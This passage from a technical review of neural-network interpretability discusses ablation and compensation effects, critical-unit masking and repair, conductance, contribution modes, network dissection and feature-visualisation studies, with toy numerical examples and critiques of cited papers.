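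They first measured how much each layer directly adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the total change in that score. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

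To find out why, they compared the later layers' direct contributions before and after each replacement. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18, which combines information from different words, caused layer 20 to contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. When a middle layer was replaced, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

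A unit that compensates for another's removal may contribute nothing to the output of the intact network. Suppose an input signal u is 1, a unit x copies it, a later unit computes b = ReLU(u − x), and the output is x + b. In the intact network, x is 1 and b is 0. Removing x raises b to 1, so the output stays at 1. The four on/off combinations of x and b give the same outputs as those of h1 and h2 in the first network, with an interaction of −1. Only the activations distinguish the two cases, since the duplicate h2 is 1 both before and after h1 is removed, while b becomes active only after x is removed.

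The other response, weaker suppression, occurs in the first network. Removing h1 lowers p from 2 to 1 and q from 1 to 0, and these two changes cancel.

It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain the compensation there. They speculate that training itself occasionally disables parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work without those parts. They also warn against treating a weak ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant, since the more important components may have the best backup.

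These results concern whole layers of a language model, and they may not apply to single units in an image classifier. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Veit and others, which found that image classifiers with skip connections behave like collections of shallower networks whose layers often don't depend on one another. Such a network could keep working after losing a layer even if no other layer compensated, because many routes bypass that layer.

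In LeNet, units below fc2 have no direct effect with which to compare the total. One can still examine how fc2 responds. When one removes an fc1 neuron, the change in the logit for class k is exactly

TE = sum of w_ki · (change in a_i) over the fc2 neurons i

Suppose the negative terms add up to −3 and the positive ones to +2, for a total of −1. The +2 may not be compensation, because the fc1 neuron may have been activating fc2 neurons that lower the logit. The best candidates for compensation are fc2 neurons that are inactive in the intact network and raise the logit once the fc1 neuron is removed.

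## What the effects predict and what they leave unexplained

An ATE measures how removing one unit changes the network's output, averaged over one set of images. Researchers usually want to draw wider conclusions from it. They may want to predict how the network will perform on new images after several units are removed, explain why it gave one image a particular label, or find out what a unit detects. Each use needs its own evidence. For example, the network can need a unit to recognize a class even if nobody knows what that unit detects.

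### Masking the critical units

Ahmad and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, using ten ImageNet classes. They used part of the validation images to find each class's critical units and ranked these units within each layer by the size of their effects. They then masked the top-ranked units in every layer and measured accuracy for that class on the remaining images. In all four networks, average accuracy fell sharply before they masked 20% of the critical units, most clearly in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Masking half of the critical units removed at most 3.8% of all units on average.

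These results suggest that effects measured one unit at a time can predict the damage from removing several units together on new images. However, the main paper includes no random masks for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the damage depends on which units were masked and how much on the number masked in each layer.

A mask that removes a small percentage of all units can still remove much of one layer. In the LeNet graph for the digit 3, half of the critical units would be about 16 of the 226 hidden units, or 7%. But they would include, on average, 5.5 channels, a quarter of those in conv1 and a quarter of those in conv2. Drawing 16 hidden units at random from the whole network would remove only about 1.6 channels. A fair comparison therefore requires random masks with the same number of units in each layer.

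Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by removing units from only one layer. They set channels to zero in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the 365 scene classes of Places. They ranked the layer's 512 channels by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell one class from all the others. They computed the ranking on training images and tested it on separate images. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights the class and everything else equally, so chance is 50%. The results for ski resorts were as follows.

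| Channels removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 top-ranked channels did far more damage to this class than removing all the others, and the pattern was similar across the 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important channels lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues did not use random masks here either, but the ranking clearly matters, because a random set of 20 channels would contain fewer than one of the top 20 on average.

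The top-ranked channels for ski resorts also affect other scenes. Ski resorts make up 0.27% of the images, so misclassifying all of them would account for less than half of the 0.7-point drop in overall accuracy. The four most important channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes.

### Switching off harmful units

Ahmad and colleagues propose repairing a network without retraining it by switching off harmful units, which might correct some of its errors. They either set the harmful units to zero or cut their connections to the critical units in the next layer. They tried this on all ten digits in LeNet and on ten animal classes in the four ImageNet networks. They report that it improves the prediction of the class and corrects wrong predictions.

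The size of the improvement is hard to judge from the plots. The vertical axes show "normalised" accuracy, with 1.00 as the highest label, but the main paper doesn't define 1.00. If it is the intact network's accuracy, any improvement would lie above the highest label. If it is the best accuracy reached, a curve rising from 0.95 to 1.00 would mean an improvement of about 5%. The horizontal axes run from 0 to 1 and have a percent sign, so they could cover 1% of the harmful units or all of them.

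More seriously, the main paper gives no accuracy for the other classes. The fc2 neuron from the earlier example averages 9 on sevens and 1 on other digits, with a weight of 0.2 to the logit for 7 and −0.2 to the others. It is harmful for the digit 3, because removing it raises the logit for 3 by 0.2 on the average three. But on the average seven, removing it raises the logit for 3 by 1.8 and lowers the logit for 7 by 1.8, so the margin between them shrinks by 3.6. The repair would help the network recognise threes but could make it mistake sevens for threes.

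Accuracy on threes alone can't reveal this damage. A network that classifies every image as a 3 gets all the threes right, but its balanced accuracy for telling threes from other digits is 50%. A convincing repair test would therefore report balanced accuracy or accuracy over all ten digits.

### From a class graph to a single image

Ahmad and colleagues also use the critical units to mark the regions of an image that support its label. For a unit i in one layer, they combine the responses of the critical units connected to it in the layer below:

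s_i = (1/J) · (sum of f(w_ji, a_j) over the J critical units j)

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, w_ji is the filter or weight that connects it to unit i, and f is the resulting response. The researchers then enlarge the result to the size of the image. To compare this method with others, they combine the maps of the critical units in the last convolutional layer.

The formula uses the treatment effects to choose the units but not to weight them, so a critical unit with an effect of −0.01 can contribute more to the map than one with an effect of −2 if its response is stronger. The chosen units are the same for every image of a class. If a unit that matters only for sevens with a bar is critical for the class, the graph used to explain a seven without a bar still includes it.

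They tested the maps for stability by adding white noise to the test images. For each image, they took the largest distance between the map of the original and the maps of noisy copies, which they call the Lipschitz estimate. A low value means small changes in the image barely change the map. Their method had lower values than the seven or eight other methods it was compared with on LeNet, on ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on all four ImageNet networks.

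Part of this stability comes from the method itself. The paper estimates the class graph from the validation images and uses the same graph for the original and the noisy copies, so noise could change the activations but not the selection of units. Averaging over several units and enlarging a coarse map also smooth out small differences. The distance also depends on the scale of the map, since halving every value halves the distance, and the main text doesn't state whether the maps from different methods were put on a common scale.

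A simple control would be to build maps from an equal number of random units in the same layer, also chosen before adding the noise. If those maps were just as stable, the low values would not be evidence for the causal selection. Stability alone is also not enough, because a method that always marked the centre of the image would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

The second test, IROF (iterative removal of features), checks whether the marked regions matter to the network. It divides the image into patches, ranks them by their average importance in the map and replaces more and more of the top-ranked patches with their mean value. The score is the area above the curve of the class probability, relative to the original probability. For example, if the probability falls to 50%, 20% and 10% of its original value as patches are replaced in three equal steps, the average drop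 is 73%. A map that ranks irrelevant patches first would get a lower score because the probability would fall later.

On this test, the causal maps did better than most of the other methods for LeNet and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and about as well as Excitation Backprop, which traces a decision backwards through the network. On ImageNet, Ahmad and colleagues call all the methods comparable. The case for their maps on large networks therefore depends mainly on stability, which the fixed graph makes more likely. IROF also shares a problem with ablation. An image with several blanked patches can be unlike anything in the training data, which may cause part of the fall in probability.

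### Conductance, a measure without removal

Other methods estimate the importance of a hidden unit for one image without removing the unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and move in a straight line to the real image x. At each step they multiply the change in the unit by the sensitivity of the output to that unit, and they add up the products. With F for the output, y for the unit's activation and α for the position along the line from 0 to 1, the conductance is

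Cond(y) = sum over pixels i of (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα

For a channel, they add up the conductances of all its positions. The conductances of a whole layer always sum to F(x) − F(x′).

They also compare conductance with a simpler measure, the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, multiplied by the unit's activation. If the network were linear, removing the unit would lower the output by this product. The table gives these measures for the three two-unit networks from the section on redundancy and for a single unit y that feeds min(y, 1). Both activations rise together from 0 to 1 in the first three rows, and y rises from 0 to 2 in the last.

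| Output | Effect of removing one unit | Gradient × activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (h1 + h2)/2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(y, 1), with y = 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is based on an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who print max where the calculation requires min. The output has levelled off at y = 2, so the gradient there is zero, although the output depends entirely on y. Conductance gives the right answer because it includes the earlier part of the path, where the output was still rising. In the first three rows it equals the Shapley value, so it has the same advantage for redundant units and also fails to show how the two units interact.

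In LeNet's fc2, the conductance for a logit is exactly

w · (a(x) − a(x′))

where w is the neuron's weight to the logit. Removing the neuron has an effect of −w·a(x), so the two measures agree, apart from the sign, if the neuron is silent on the baseline image. If a neuron with a weight of 0.5 has an activation of 10 on a seven and 6 on a black image, its conductance is 2, while removing it has an effect of −5. Conductance leaves out the part of the signal that the neuron also produces for a blank image, so in this layer it corresponds to replacing the activation with its black-image value instead of zero.

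Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with the results of removing filters one at a time. They used 100 ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, and 100 sentences with a network that classifies text as positive or negative.

| Measure | Correlation with ablation, photographs | Correlation with ablation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
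| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

On the photographs, a filter's activation gives almost no information about the effect of removing it. Gradient × activation predicts that effect best, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this as an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The similarity is an advantage for someone who wants to predict the effects of single removals with little computation.

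Conductance did better than gradient × activation at selecting filters that identify a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few selected filters to distinguish five ImageNet classes, and repeated this for four sets of classes. With five filters, the average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient × activation. With 20 filters, the gap was smaller, at 88% and 84%. Thus the measure that best predicts the effect of removing a filter isn't necessarily the best for finding filters that carry information about a class.

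They also removed the filters with the highest conductance for each photograph until the predicted label changed. This took an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten.

### Channels that contribute together

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looks for groups of channels in ResNet-50 that act together. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it calculates how much each channel in selected layers contributes to the highest logit. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent data with a few active components at a time, then breaks these contributions down into "modes", which are weighted groups of channels that tend to contribute to the same images.

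These contributions should agree closely with ablation near the output. ResNet-50 computes its logits from the last block's output by averaging over positions and taking a weighted sum, so if the calculation starts from zero activation, a channel's contribution there is its ablation effect with the sign reversed. In earlier layers, the two measures can differ in the same way conductance and ablation do in the two-unit networks.

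A channel's ATE combines positive and negative contributions from different positions into one net figure. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative contributions at others. This correlation was weaker in later layers.

To test the modes, the study removed channels from ResNet-50 and measured accuracy on both the target class and a random other class, a comparison Ahmad and colleagues did not make in their main masking test. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class, greatly reduced accuracy on spiders but barely affected the other class. When only the selected channels were kept, the network could recognise little besides spiders. Across the 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on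 activations.

The modes use only positive contributions, so they cannot identify harmful channels. They also describe groups of channels, so a channel with a large weight in a mode may still have a small effect when removed alone.

### Naming what a unit detects

A large effect on the logit for 7 doesn't show what in the image caused the unit to respond. A unit whose removal lowers that logit by 2 has an ATE of −2 whether it detects the top bar, the slanted stem or the empty space at the lower left, or produces the same signal for every digit.

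Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. An ATE for a class establishes neither condition, because it measures the part's effect on the score for that class, whatever concept is involved. Freiesleben concludes that the evidence that single units represent concepts is very weak, because the units often respond only weakly to the supposed concept and do not have its functional role.

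Bau and colleagues measure the first condition with network dissection, which compares a channel's activity with the objects in an image. They mark the positions where the channel is in the top 1% of its activations, and a separate program marks the positions that show each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The agreement between the two is the intersection over union:

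IoU = (share of positions marked by both) / (share marked by at least one)

Each channel is labelled with the concept that has the highest IoU, and channels below 4% are left out of the list of matches for a layer. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 had channels that matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The training labels named only scenes, so the network had learned to detect these objects without labels for them.

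The labels can suggest a closer match than the IoUs support, but an IoU is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is. Channel 150, the "airplane" detector, has an IoU of 9%. If airplanes covered 1% of all positions, the same share that the channel marks, only about 17% of the marked region would show an airplane. If airplanes covered only 0.1% of positions, the highest possible IoU would be 10%, and an IoU of 9% would mean that the channel marked about 91% of the airplane area. Bau and colleagues also tested the channel by using its peak activation to distinguish airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, and its balanced accuracy was 85.6%.

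The labels and the effects on classes are related, but neither can replace the other. Channels among the four most important for many classes tended to match a concept more closely than channels important for only one class or none, so a channel that one class depends on heavily may be among the hardest to label. Even for the snow channel, the drop in accuracy on ski resorts doesn't prove that the network lost its ability to use snow, because the channel may also respond to something else in those photographs.

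Another way to name a unit's feature is to look at images that activate it strongly. Researchers can pick such images from a dataset or create them with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the unit's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether these images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw nine reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, then two copies of a new photograph, each with a square covering a different part of it. They had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

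| Reference images | Correct answers, online participants | Correct answers, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Natural photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |

Even without references, participants did somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. A simple rule that always chose the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time. Feature visualisations improved accuracy by only seven points over no references, and ordinary photographs helped online participants just as much.

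People did very well on a few units and were close to chance on most, so some channels do have a feature that people can recognise. The squares also had a fixed size and might not have covered the decisive feature exactly. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people understand what drives a unit just because its strongest images look alike.

### Treating the image and measuring the unit

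One can also reverse the ablation experiment by changing the image and measuring the response of the unit. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, did this with AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They altered ImageNet photographs in 12 ways, including erasing a rectangle, removing the colour, blurring and rotating, and calculated how much of the variation in each unit's activation came from each alteration. One of their measures is the first-order Sobol index:

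S = (variance of the unit's mean activation across settings of one alteration) / (total variance of the activation)

For example, suppose a unit's mean activation is 9 on colour images and 7 on grey ones, each making up half of the images. The variance of these two means is 1, so if the total variance is 4, colour removal accounts for a quarter of it. Because alterations can also interact, Kharyuk and colleagues calculated Shapley values too, this time to divide the variance among the alterations rather than an output among units.

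The image's class generally accounted for a larger share of the variation in layers closer to the output, but some deep units remained sensitive to simple changes such as the loss of colour. As a check, Kharyuk and colleagues used the sensitivity values to weaken or amplify activations inside the network. For some alterations, including blurring and colour removal, the pattern of accuracies tended to change most when the sensitivity values came from the alteration applied to the image. The results varied between networks and measures, so this is only partial confirmation.

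Like class selectivity, sensitivity to an alteration is not the same as an effect on the output, because it takes no account of a unit's outgoing weights. In LeNet's fc2, one can combine the two kinds of measurement exactly. If an alteration changes the image from x to x*, the logit changes by

sum over neurons j of w_j · (a_j(x*) − a_j(x))

Each term is the part of the change that passes through one neuron. If the alteration silences a neuron completely, a_j(x*) is zero and the term is −w_j·a_j(x), which equals the effect of removing that neuron. Otherwise, the term and the effect of removal can differ in size or sign.

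In earlier layers, one can alter the image and remove the unit in the same experiment. For example, to test whether a unit passes on information about the top bar of a 7, one could erase the bar and record the logit for 7 with and without the unit.

| Network | Logit with the bar | Logit without the bar | Effect of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Unit A removed | 7 | 6 | 1 |
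| Unit B removed | 7 | 3 | 4 |

On the original image, removing either unit lowers the logit by 3. But without unit A, the bar adds only 1 to the logit instead of 4, so most of the bar's influence depends on A. Without unit B, the bar still adds 4, so B supports the 7 in some other way. Erasing the bar may also disturb other features, and another unit that does the same job could hide A's role. The test would therefore need many images of sevens and several ways of removing the bar.
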